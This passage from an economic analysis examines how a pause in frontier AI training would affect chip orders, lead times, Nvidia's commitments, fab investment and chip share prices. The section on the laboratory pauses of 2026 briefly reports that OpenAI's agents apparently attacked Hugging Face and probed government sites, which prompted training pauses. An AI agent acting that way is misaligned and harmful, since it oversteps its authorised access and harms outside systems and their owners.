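If a pause did not apply everywhere, exempt buyers could take some of the chips that paused developers stopped ordering. Chinese companies would be the obvious candidates if the United States paused alone, but they had just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been falling. If they accounted for 5 percent of purchases, they would have to buy six times as many chips to replace the quarter of orders that frontier developers withdraw in the middle case.

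China's leading AI companies might struggle to pay for so many chips. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the top six together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American export rules are another obstacle, although the Chinese companies want more chips than they can get legally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling.

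A pause could weaken one of the US export rules. American exporters that sell H200 chips to China must certify that the sale does not divert capacity from the US market. CNAS doubts that any company can credibly certify this while everyone is competing for the same factories. If American developers stopped ordering chips, exporters could make that claim much more easily, and Nvidia would have a stronger reason to make it.

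Buyers below a compute threshold could matter more, since they face no export controls. Each spends far less than a frontier developer. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, 35 times as much as MiniMax spent in a year. But there are many such buyers, and cheaper chips would help them catch up by copying methods the leaders have already tested. They too would have to stop as they approached the threshold, so this demand would last longer if the threshold were higher.

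Frontier developers could also keep many of their chips and use them to train smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Under a limit at GPT-4's level, like the one in the 2023 open letter, a laboratory could fill its data centres with permitted runs. Chip makers would then lose few orders, and researchers could continue most of the experiments that lead to stronger models.

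## Lead times and existing commitments

If a pause cut new chip orders by a tenth or a third, factories would still deliver the chips customers had already ordered. Deliveries would begin to fall only months later, and a short pause could be over by then. The delay depends on how long each stage of production takes and how much it costs to back out of existing commitments.

### Following one chip backwards

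Lead time is the time between ordering or starting something and having it in use. The building that houses an AI chip often has a longer lead time than the chip. Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a data centre costing about $3 billion, and two to three years for a very large site or power plant costing $10–30 billion. Individual projects vary widely. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four to five years. American power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have taken two to six years.

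A company loses little money by dropping a data centre that is still being planned. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, notes that Microsoft was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects" and had cancelled equipment orders for several sites. But its total spending kept rising.

Once construction is under way, the owner compares what the finished site will earn with the remaining cost. Suppose a site costs $10 billion for the building and power supply and $30 billion for chips, and the owner expects it to earn $44 billion. A pause lowers the expected earnings to $32 billion. If work has not begun, the owner drops the site, because building it would lose $8 billion. If the building and power supply are already finished, the owner still buys the chips, because spending another $30 billion brings in $32 billion.

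The chips arrive in servers, which engineers have to connect and test. According to Tom's Hardware, hyperscalers got Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. Epoch AI allows three to six months between a chip's sale and its use, which may therefore be too long for the best-prepared buyers.

Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, most of which is manufacturing time. An advanced silicon wafer typically spends three to five months in the fab, and packaging and testing add about six weeks. Packaging joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that can exchange data with the processor very quickly. CNAS describes packaging as the tightest bottleneck in 2023 but reports that memory and processor wafers have since become scarcer. High-bandwidth memory adds to the shortage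 because it uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

TSMC can switch a production slot to a different chip until it starts the wafer, as it did when Nvidia replaced the H200 with Vera Rubin. After that, the wafer can only become the chip it was started for. Cancelling then wastes the work already done, and the loss grows once the packaging company has attached expensive memory.

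Making more chips requires more machines, which ASML and other suppliers take about 12 to 18 months to deliver. Epoch AI expects a major upgrade of an existing fab to take about two years in total. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also assumes that companies can substantially expand fab capacity in just under two years.

Estimates for a new fab range more widely. CNAS gives two to four years, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) three to five, and Epoch AI four to five. They partly measure different things. Construction alone took about two and a half years for American fabs between 2010 and 2020, but Epoch AI also counts permits and other preparation, and its estimate ends somewhere between the first chips and full production.

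| Stage | Usual time | When stopping becomes expensive |
|---|---|---|
| New fab | 2–5 years | When construction begins |
| More machines in an existing fab | About 2 years | When the fab orders the machines |
| Very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | When construction begins |
| Ordinary data centre | 1–2 years | When construction begins |
| Wafer processing | 3–5 months | When the first layer is printed |
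| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | When memory and processor are joined |
| Installing servers | 1–6 months | When the buyer accepts delivery |

These lead times overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The effect of a pause would also depend on how far along each project was. Servers already in transit would almost certainly reach their buyers, while a fab still being designed might never open. Contracts can make a project expensive to cancel at an earlier stage. CNAS reports that customers have already booked all the output of TSMC's planned fourth fab in Arizona, although construction has not started.

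### Larger projects and longer waits

Epoch AI argues that lead times grow as developers scale up. Renting a few hundred chips takes almost no time, but a developer that wants $300 billion worth may need someone to build new fabs. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. A simple formula roughly reproduces its estimates:

lead time in years ≈ log₁₀(investment ÷ $30 million)

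This gives two years for an investment of $3 billion and four years for $300 billion.

The second half of the argument is that a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if it failed, so investors would rather expand tenfold, see what the new models earn, and then decide again. As lead times grow, they have to wait longer for each result. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was multiplying it by 2.2 each year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

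Investors do not seem to have waited in 2026. OpenAI's compute was on course to grow about fourfold, and its suppliers signed contracts for years ahead. Epoch AI itself notes that better forecasts of returns could let investors commit sooner, and that the extra lead time per tenfold increase might be only four months.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether investors commit money in steps or years ahead. Investors who proceed in steps could stop after the current one and would have few commitments beyond it, while those who had committed years ahead would have many half-finished projects that are cheaper to complete than to abandon.

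In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt look for limits that money cannot quickly remove. They conclude that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep chip makers from producing enough capacity for more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. This makes some scenarios in which AI soon transforms the economy less likely, but they still consider a significant expansion of production plausible.

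Chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year and every chip ran constantly at peak speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034. The limit is several hundred times higher, so it rules out explosive growth but would hardly constrain a continuation of the current trend.

Skilled workers could matter more when production restarts after a long pause. A fab needs engineers, scientists and experienced technicians. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that formal education alone often does not prepare people for a fab's production jobs. If fab owners let these workers go, buying the machines again would not immediately restore output.

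In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele finds that designers could probably shorten the time between a finished chip design and mass production if they spent more than is currently worthwhile. After a pause, getting a new chip out a few months earlier might be worth the extra expense.

Fab construction would be harder to speed up. *GATE* assumes that the extra cost of expanding compute rises with the fourth power of the speed, so doubling the speed multiplies that cost by 16. For ordinary capital, such as machines in other industries, it assumes the cost would only quadruple. These are modelling assumptions about expansion, but companies can stop investing much faster than they can start again.

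### Nvidia's commitments

A purchase obligation is a commitment to buy goods or services that costs money to cancel. In October 2025, Nvidia had $50.3 billion of commitments for production, supply and capacity, according to the filing quoted in *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, and expected to pay nearly all of it by January 2027. A year later, its commitments were almost eight times as large and ran much further into the future.

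The table combines Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* with the October figures that Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2028 covers almost the same period as calendar 2027.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92bn | $69bn |
| 2028 | $87bn | $203bn |
| 2029 | $88bn | $92bn |
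| 2030 and later | $12bn | $26bn |
| **Total** | **$279bn** | **$390bn** |

The $203 billion for fiscal 2028 is close to the full cost of what Nvidia would need that year. Including its forecast for the current quarter, Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 comes to about $424 billion. It expects revenue to grow 75 percent the following year, to about $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent, so producing those goods would cost about $200–208 billion. This comparison is approximate because Nvidia pays for some parts well before it sells the finished product. But if a pause began in early 2027, Nvidia would already have contracts for roughly a year of supplies at its planned rate of growth.

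Three months earlier, in July, Nvidia had committed only $87 billion for fiscal 2028, a little over 40 percent of the likely need. A pause announced then would have left it much freer to cut production in 2027. Nvidia still has that freedom for fiscal 2029, for which its commitments are worth less than half those for fiscal 2028.

Most of the recent increase is for memory, which Nvidia buys under contracts lasting several years. Nvidia is also paying for other parts of its supply chain to expand. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports a packaging agreement with Amkor worth nearly $3 billion and investments of billions at SPIL, another packaging company. Kinsus, which makes the boards that connect chips to the rest of a server, plans to raise its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. These suppliers would have machines and workers in place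 even if Nvidia later ordered less.

Nvidia's prepayments to suppliers for capacity came to about $3.5 billion in October 2025, down from $5 billion in January. Cancelling orders would not recover this money unless the suppliers agreed to a refund.

Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion in July to $102 billion in October, according to Hardwareluxx. The July total consisted of $29 billion of cloud services for Nvidia's own research and $45 billion of leases that had not yet begun. About $20 billion of those leases were for sites that Nvidia expects to hand over to other companies. Some of its own leases will run for up to 20 years, and some will not start until fiscal 2033. A two-year pause could therefore begin and end before Nvidia paid any rent on some of these sites.

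TSMC is less willing to rely on forecasts of AI demand. Its chief executive told investors that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure", CNAS reports. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand disappears. Even so, it announced $56 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 and plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. It can still slow much of the Arizona programme, because it hasn't yet built most of the fabs there.

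### Cancelling, delaying, reselling and defaulting

Nvidia is bound by its commitments to suppliers, which are separate from its customers' contracts with it. If customers withdrew, Nvidia would still have parts on the way but fewer buyers for the finished chips. It could respond in several ways, with very different effects on supply.

Nvidia could probably afford to cancel its orders with suppliers and compensate them. If it lost 34 percent of its orders from customers, the highest estimate in the previous section, and had to pay for the same share of its fiscal 2028 commitments without using any of the parts, the cost would be about $69 billion. Its operating profit in the latest quarter was $77.5 billion, although profits would fall during a pause. The contracts therefore do not guarantee that the chips will be made.

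But Nvidia would usually do better by making the chips and selling them at a discount. Its gross margin is about 75 percent, so producing a chip costs it roughly a quarter of the price, and it could cut prices by half and still make a profit. If it has to pay for the parts anyway, any price above the cost of finishing the chip leaves it better off than not finishing it. This is a strong reason to expect deliveries to continue for some time, even if the original customers no longer want the chips at the old price.

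Delaying deliveries spreads the loss between buyer and supplier. A memory maker might let Nvidia take half of its order a year later in exchange for a longer contract. Production would then fall in the first year and partly recover in the second. Suppliers could refuse if they needed the money to repay loans for new factories. They might agree more readily if phone and computer makers were waiting to buy the memory.

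Buyers could also sell what they no longer need, which works well when one company is in trouble but less well when the whole industry is selling. A filing by Nvidia (2026) describes agreements that would soften the effect. Nvidia promises to rent some capacity from specialized AI cloud companies that buy its hardware. Its obligation shrinks when other customers use that capacity, and the cloud companies can sell it to anyone who pays more. The agreements were worth $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October. If a pause drove away other customers, Nvidia would have to pay for more of the unused capacity itself.

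Finally, a company may run out of money and default. OpenAI has agreed to rent about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity at the Ohio campus for 20 years. Nvidia has guaranteed some of the payments, so it would have to cover part of the rent and power bills if OpenAI defaulted during a pause. But each guarantee takes effect only when its lease starts, and the first of nine phases should be ready in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. If a pause in 2027 stopped the project before then, the builder and its lenders would bear most of the loss. Nvidia would lose the sales it expected, which it estimates at $150–200 billion for each generation of chips installed there.

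A pause would probably not release buyers from their contracts. Many commercial contracts excuse a party when a new law makes it impossible or illegal to do what it promised, but a ban on frontier training would not make it illegal to buy chips or rent a building. A cap on chip production might excuse suppliers, because they could no longer legally deliver.

### Past losses of demand

Nvidia's H20 chip is the clearest recent case of a government decision suddenly removing demand. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess stock and purchase obligations, equal to about 10 percent of the quarter's revenue. Its revenue from customers headquartered in China fell from $9.7 billion that quarter to $4.0 billion the next.

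Little of the lost business returned quickly. Nvidia recovered $180 million of the charge in the following quarter. It received some licences in August, but they had brought in only about $50 million of revenue by late October. By then, Nvidia's recorded liabilities for purchases it no longer needed had risen to $2.77 billion, from $2.1 billion in January. These liabilities cover all its products, so the increase is not entirely due to the H20.

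Nvidia's total revenue still rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion between the two quarters, because other customers kept buying more. A pause could affect most of Nvidia's largest customers at once, leaving it with fewer alternative buyers. On the other hand, the chips that frontier developers order are useful to almost anyone who runs AI models, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market under earlier export rules, and few buyers elsewhere wanted it.

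The memory industry is a better guide to how quickly manufacturers respond. Demand for phones and computers weakened in mid-2022. About four months later, SK Hynix announced that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. In November, after about five months, Micron announced that it would start about 20 percent fewer wafers. Samsung, the largest producer, did not announce a production cut until April 2023, about nine months after demand weakened.

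The largest effect came after the slump had ended, when low investment in 2023 and 2024 left memory makers unable to meet the surge in demand from AI companies. CNAS reports that prices for some working memory rose by more than 600 percent in 2025.

Memory makers were cautious with good reason. Repeated booms and slumps have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones. They know that a factory ordered during a shortage may open during a glut. If a pause surprised them halfway through the present expansion, they would probably cut investment quickly.

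An AI developer facing a six-month pause might keep its chip orders, even if it had no immediate use for all the chips, to avoid losing its place in the queue. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers expected a long downturn and cancelled chip orders. Chip makers gave the capacity to other customers, and the carmakers could not get it back when sales recovered. The shortage cost them an estimated $210 billion in 2021, and unfinished cars sat in factory lots because they lacked chips worth a few dollars.

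The telecom bust after 2000 shows what can happen when owners run out of money. During the internet boom, network companies borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Share prices collapsed in 2000, investment fell from 2001, and Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002. The fibre stayed in the ground, and new owners who bought networks for a fraction of their original cost could offer capacity cheaply. But makers of new fibre and equipment had few orders for years.

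Unused AI chips would lose value much faster than fibre did, because much better chips would soon be available. The buildings and power connections around them would last longer. After a pause of several years, a new owner might replace the old chips at the same site without waiting years for construction and power.

### Deliveries during and after a pause

An example shows how the delay affects pauses of different lengths. As in the earlier example, the world has 100 chips, factories deliver 50 a year, and owners retire 10 a year. A pause cuts new orders by 40 percent on its first day, and orders recover fully on the day it ends. Deliveries follow orders by a fixed L months. Here L is 12, roughly how far ahead Nvidia has contracted for its full supply.

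| Length of pause | Months with lower deliveries | Stock when the pause ends | Stock at that time without a pause | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 13–18 | 120 | 120 | 10 |
| Two years | 13–36 | 160 | 180 | 40 |
| Five years | 13–72 | 220 | 300 | 100 |

The six-month pause ends before deliveries have changed, so developers resume training with as many chips as they would have had anyway. Six months later, deliveries fall from an annual rate of 50 to 30 and stay there for half a year. The dip comes while developers are trying to catch up and probably want more chips than usual. By month 18 the world has 150 chips instead of 160.

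During a two-year pause, the shortfall in deliveries begins in the second year, and half of it occurs before the pause ends. Deliveries then remain low for another year. A five-year pause gives lower orders much more time to affect supply, so four fifths of the shortfall occurs before it ends.

The calculation can be written as

shortfall when the pause ends = s × D × (P − L)

final shortfall = s × D × P

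where s is the lost share of orders, D is annual deliveries, P is the length of the pause in years, and L is the delay in years. If P is shorter than L, there is no shortfall when the pause ends. A longer delay changes when the shortfall appears but not its final size. With a delay of six months, the world would be 30 chips short at the end of a two-year pause. With a delay of 18 months, it would be 10 short. In both cases the final shortfall is 40.

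The 40 percent cut is deliberately large so that the effects are easy to see. With the 7.4 percent loss from the middle case in the previous section, a two-year pause would leave the world with about 213 chips at month 36 instead of 220, a difference many users might not notice.

Real orders would fall and recover less neatly. Buyers might stockpile before a restriction, or all place large orders on the day it ended. Some deliveries would also fall before L months had passed, because companies can stop early-stage orders.

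Postponing fabs would add a second, slower dip. If owners put off new fabs and machines at the start of a pause in early 2027, the missing capacity would affect production from about 2029, when a two-year pause would be ending. Existing fabs would have kept running, but developers who wanted to expand would find fewer new ones opening, much as AI companies did after the memory slump.

The delay also changes the earlier estimates of how much compute would exist after a pause, because they assumed that buyers could change their spending on the first day. The table below compares them with cases where compute keeps growing 2.5-fold for one more year because of existing commitments. All figures are multiples of the world's stock of AI compute when the pause begins.

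| Chip purchases | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Grow for one year, then stop | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Stay flat from the first day | 1.5 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Grow for one year, then stay flat | 1.6 | 5.3 | 25 |

Even if buyers placed no new orders, existing commitments could leave the world with 2.5 times as much compute after two years. Gan's research equation implies that development that would take 18 months at full speed would then take about 13, rather than the full 18 if purchases had stopped at once. The investment argument therefore holds, and a pause prevents an overhang, only if buyers also refuse chips they have already agreed to buy and Nvidia leaves those chips unsold rather than offering them to someone else at a lower price.

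The one-year delay is an estimate based mainly on Nvidia's contracts, but Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres. They can change their plans without negotiating with an outside chip designer, although they still depend on TSMC and the memory makers. The delay could also grow. Nvidia went from having secured less than half of its likely supplies for fiscal 2028 to nearly all of them in only three months. If it does the same for fiscal 2029, a pause that begins in early 2027 could leave deliveries almost unchanged for two years.

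## How expectations about a pause's length change investment

Signed contracts would keep chips arriving for about a year after a pause began. New orders would depend on what buyers expected to earn over a project's whole life, which for a fab can be 15 years or more. The announced length of a pause would cover only a small part of that period. Investors would also have to guess whether governments would extend the pause and what rules would follow it.

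### A data centre and a fab

The present value of a future income is what investors would pay for it today. If they require a return of r a year, an income of A a year from year a to year b is worth

A × (e^(−ra) − e^(−rb)) ÷ r

Two invented projects, a data centre and a chip fab, each cost $10 billion today. The data centre opens at once and earns $3 billion a year for five years, until its chips are obsolete. The fab opens in three years and then earns $2.05 billion a year for 15 years. If investors require a 10 percent annual return, each project's income is worth $11.8 billion today, or $1.8 billion more than the project costs. In this example, a pause cuts the income of both projects by 40 percent for as long as it lasts, which is a harsh assumption. In the last row of the table, investors expect the pause to outlast both projects.

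| Expected policy | Gain from the data centre | Gain from the fab |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $1.8bn | $1.8bn |
| Six-month pause | $1.2bn | $1.8bn |
| Two-year pause | −$0.4bn | $1.8bn |
| Two-year pause, then rules that cut income by 20 percent | −$1.6bn | −$0.6bn |
| Pause with no end date | −$2.9bn | −$2.9bn |

The two-year pause makes the data centre a bad investment but does not affect the fab, which opens a year after the pause ends. The rules that follow the pause are a greater risk to the fab's owner. Similarly, the length of the pause hardly changed the losses on shares in the private investor's stock-market model.

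Investors may also doubt the announced length. If governments announce a six-month pause that might become permanent, the data centre stops being worth building once investors put the chance of permanence above 29 percent, and the fab once they put it above 38 percent. Heninger observes that temporary restrictions tend to last, which gives investors some reason to worry.

A credible end date could keep construction going during the pause. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, so a company that wants one ready at the end of a two-year pause has to start by the time the pause begins. Without an end date, the company cannot know when to start.

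### The value of waiting

A company can also delay its decision. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why this option is valuable when a company cannot recover the money it invests and expects to know more later. The company should then invest only if it expects the project to be worth more than it costs.

Suppose governments announce a one-year pause, after which they will either end it or make it permanent. Investors think there is a 30 percent chance that it becomes permanent. If the owner starts the fab now, its expected gain is still positive:

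1.8 − 0.3 × 4.7 ≈ $0.4 billion

Here 4.7 is the loss of income, in billions, if the pause is permanent. If the owner instead waits a year and builds only if the pause ends, the expected gain is

0.7 × 1.8 × e^(−0.1) ≈ $1.1 billion

The owner should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. In this example, a 6 percent chance of a permanent pause is enough to justify waiting, while it would take a 38 percent chance to make the fab unprofitable on average. Uncertainty about the pause's length can therefore stop construction even when investors think a permanent pause is unlikely.

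The example leaves out competition. Waiting is worth about $0.75 billion more than building now, so building now would again be better if a year's delay cost the owner more than that in business lost to rivals. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts in October that the company did not want to leave business to others, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Waiting is also worth less for chips, because buyers can order them in smaller batches and rent them out if plans change.

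Companies that delay investment can make it up later. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009), the economist Nicholas Bloom studied sudden rises in uncertainty, such as those after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He found that output and employment fell within a few months because companies put off investment and hiring, then rebounded as companies caught up. For a time, activity rose above its earlier path.

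If AI companies behaved the same way, investment might fall most sharply while governments were negotiating and partly recover once the rules were known, even if the rules were strict. But Bloom's rebound requires the uncertainty to fade and the projects to be worth building. Negotiations that dragged on for years would delay the recovery, and a permanent ban would rule much of it out. The production limits described earlier would also constrain a rebound, because many fab owners would want new machines at once.

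The economic model *GATE* has an optional version in which investors are unsure how much work AI will automate and revise their beliefs as they learn. Its designers expect this uncertainty to lower investment, but that is an assumption about AI rather than a measurement. The model also has a single planner who chooses what is best for society, whereas real companies invest partly because they fear losing customers to each other, so they may wait less than the planner would.

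### The laboratory pauses of 2026

Several AI companies stopped part of their own training in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

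OpenAI went further in September, pausing training of its latest models after another incident with an agent. The company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). The pause therefore had a condition instead of an end date, but it covered only one company's most capable models and left its existing products on sale.

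Chip sales continued to rise. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 21 percent between the quarter ending in late July and the one ending in late October, Tom's Hardware reports. Those sales mostly reflect earlier orders, so they are weak evidence of how the pauses affected new orders.

### The fall in chip shares

On Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies and international cooperation. According to Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, INTC, AMD*, he stressed that he was not asking for a halt to training.

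Asian shares fell first when markets opened on Monday. South Korea's main index opened 3.7 percent lower, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost more than 12 percent, as 财联社's *AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何？* (2026) reports. The table shows how American trading ended that day, using figures from 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026) and 罗's *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车* (2026).

| Share or index | Main business | Change on 14 September |
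|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chip companies | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| Micron | Memory | −5.3% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | −7.6% |
| ASML, Applied Materials | Chip-making machines | more than −7% |
| Lam Research | Chip-making machines | more than −8% |
| Teradyne | Chip-testing machines | −13.3% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −0.5% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe, Workday | Business software | +4% to +7.4% |
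| CrowdStrike | Computer security | +13.9% |

The chip index had its largest one-day fall since 1 July. Equipment makers' shares fell more than Nvidia's, which is consistent with investors worrying about expansion in later years. Nvidia can keep selling chips from existing factories, but equipment makers need their customers to add or upgrade capacity. However, shares in makers of optical parts, which connect chips in data centres, also fell by 10 percent or more, which weakens this evidence.

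Interest rates and an earlier decline in chip shares make the fall harder to interpret. Mint's *US market crash* reports that investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise rates that week for the first time in more than three years. Chip shares were already 14 percent below their June level, according to The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks*. Shares in AMD and other chip companies had been falling since late August, and IBTimes Australia's *AMD Stock Sinks 5.94% to $485.46* attributes the decline before Amodei's essay to high valuations and rising bond yields.

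The two causes are hard to separate because they have the same effect in the share-price formula used earlier. If investors require a return of 12 percent and expect profits to grow by 8 percent a year, a company's value falls by 5.9 percent whether expected growth drops by a quarter of a percentage point or the required return rises by the same amount.

Two comparisons nevertheless suggest that the calls for slower development caused much of Monday's fall. AMD shares usually move about 1.8 times as much as the market, so the market's early loss of 0.8 percent would explain only 1.4 percentage points of AMD's 5.9 percent drop. The gains in software shares are stronger evidence, because higher interest rates should have hurt software companies too. Some investors had feared that better AI would replace these companies' products, and slower progress would give the companies more time to adapt.

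The 5.9 percent fall gives a rough idea of how seriously investors took the possibility of a real pause. In the private investor's model, a two-year pause immediately lowers the value of semiconductor companies by 56 percent. If fear of such a pause caused the whole fall, investors had raised its probability by about ten percentage points. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the fall reflected interest rates or a milder slowdown. It also depends on several arbitrary assumptions in the model.

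### How analysts explained it

Analysts disagreed about whether slower development would reduce spending. Billy Leung of Global X Management said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times that the executives' agreement would not change the money going into chips, power and infrastructure. He said companies would have longer to earn a return on what they had already built. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets expected projects under way to protect suppliers of memory, networking and cooling, but warned that technology share prices were based on a relentless pace of model development.

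James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management was more worried. He argued that chip shares already reflected years of rapid spending growth, which left almost no room for a slowdown, according to a Reuters report relayed by IT之家's *行业呼吁控制AI研发节奏* (2026). Chip shares were still up nearly 60 percent for the year after Monday's fall, so much of that gain could still be lost.

These views are compatible if they concern different years. Spending in 2027 might hardly change, as Leung argues, even if shares fell because investors expected less growth after 2027, as Humphries argues. 金融界 distinguishes between releasing models more slowly, ending the rapid growth of training runs and cutting data-centre spending directly. Slower releases would mostly delay revenue, while direct cuts would affect orders throughout the supply chain.

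Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth thought that credible safety rules would make long-term projects easier to finance. This is possible if investors currently fear an accident followed by a much harsher crackdown. In the fab example, the owner would prefer rules certain to cost 5 percent of its income, or about $0.6 billion, to a 20 percent chance of a permanent pause, which would cost about $0.9 billion. Kratz was more afraid of regulators overreacting than of a real slowdown in research.

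Many investors doubted that the laboratories would slow down much. Invesco pointed out that Anthropic still planned to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure. President Trump had played down the risks, and Chinese commentators had dismissed them as fearmongering. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services said he would need to see real signs of a slowdown, such as cancelled orders or abandoned data centres.

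### Spending plans in October and November

Carlson saw no such signs in the next round of company results. The table compares what companies planned before Amodei's essay with what they said afterwards. The hyperscalers' figures come from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Plan | Before 12 September | October or November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capital expenditure in 2026 | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | Capital expenditure in 2026 | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
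| Meta | Capital expenditure in 2026 | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | Capital expenditure in 2026 | $175bn | $170bn |
| TSMC | Capital expenditure in 2026 | $60–64bn | $60–64bn |
| ASML | Growth in production capacity | 30% in 2027 and again in 2028 | Seeking more for 2028 |
| Nvidia | Revenue growth in fiscal 2028 | about 70% | 75% |

Only Microsoft lowered its figure among these companies, and it blamed outside cloud providers for delivering capacity late. Chittum reports that Microsoft still expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter. Nvidia raised its growth forecast because demand was stronger and it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

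Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its 2026 capital spending budget but raised its sales growth forecast to 44 percent. 张 reports that the company will also add another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, and has brought forward the opening of its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027.

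TSMC said it had seen no sign of weaker demand, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). The company had checked its customers' finances, their data-centre construction and the available power, and still expected shortages to worsen in 2027. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was planning prudently for that year, but *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (Exame, 2026) links his caution to expensive components and a weak outlook for consumer products, not to calls to slow AI.

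ASML offers the most relevant evidence about long-term expectations, because its customers buy machines for production several years ahead. IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that customers had raised their forecasts, "driven primarily by their views on the size and duration of AI-related investments." Some wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030. If they had come to expect a long pause, they should have become more cautious about those years. However, expressing interest commits customers to little, and those who fear a shortage may ask for machines early to get a place in the queue. ASML also plans to raise its prices from 2027, according to The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears AI spending boom is running out* (2026).

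Forecasts for the hyperscalers did not fall either. IT之家 reports that in September Bank of America expected the five largest to spend about $1.08 trillion in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that by November the bank's estimate for hyperscalers was as high as $1.163 trillion, although the two figures may not cover the same companies.

Investors worried more about the companies' finances than about a pause. Meta's shares fell nearly 7 percent after it raised its spending plans, and the cost of insuring its debt reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its results, partly because its search business was growing more slowly. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion left after capital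 expenditure over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Companies with less spare cash would have to react sooner if a pause made lenders nervous.

The autumn results show that a call for slower development, without a law or a binding agreement, did not lead large companies to announce lower spending within about two months. They are much weaker evidence about an enforced pause, because most spending for 2026 was already under contract and few investors seem to have expected governments to act. Zavier Wong of the trading platform eToro thought chip makers would be affected quickly if their largest buyers slowed down, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

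### Buying before a restriction begins

Expecting a restriction can also lead companies to front-load investment, which means buying or building earlier than planned to get ahead of a rule. Chinese companies have done this repeatedly since the United States began limiting their access to advanced chips.

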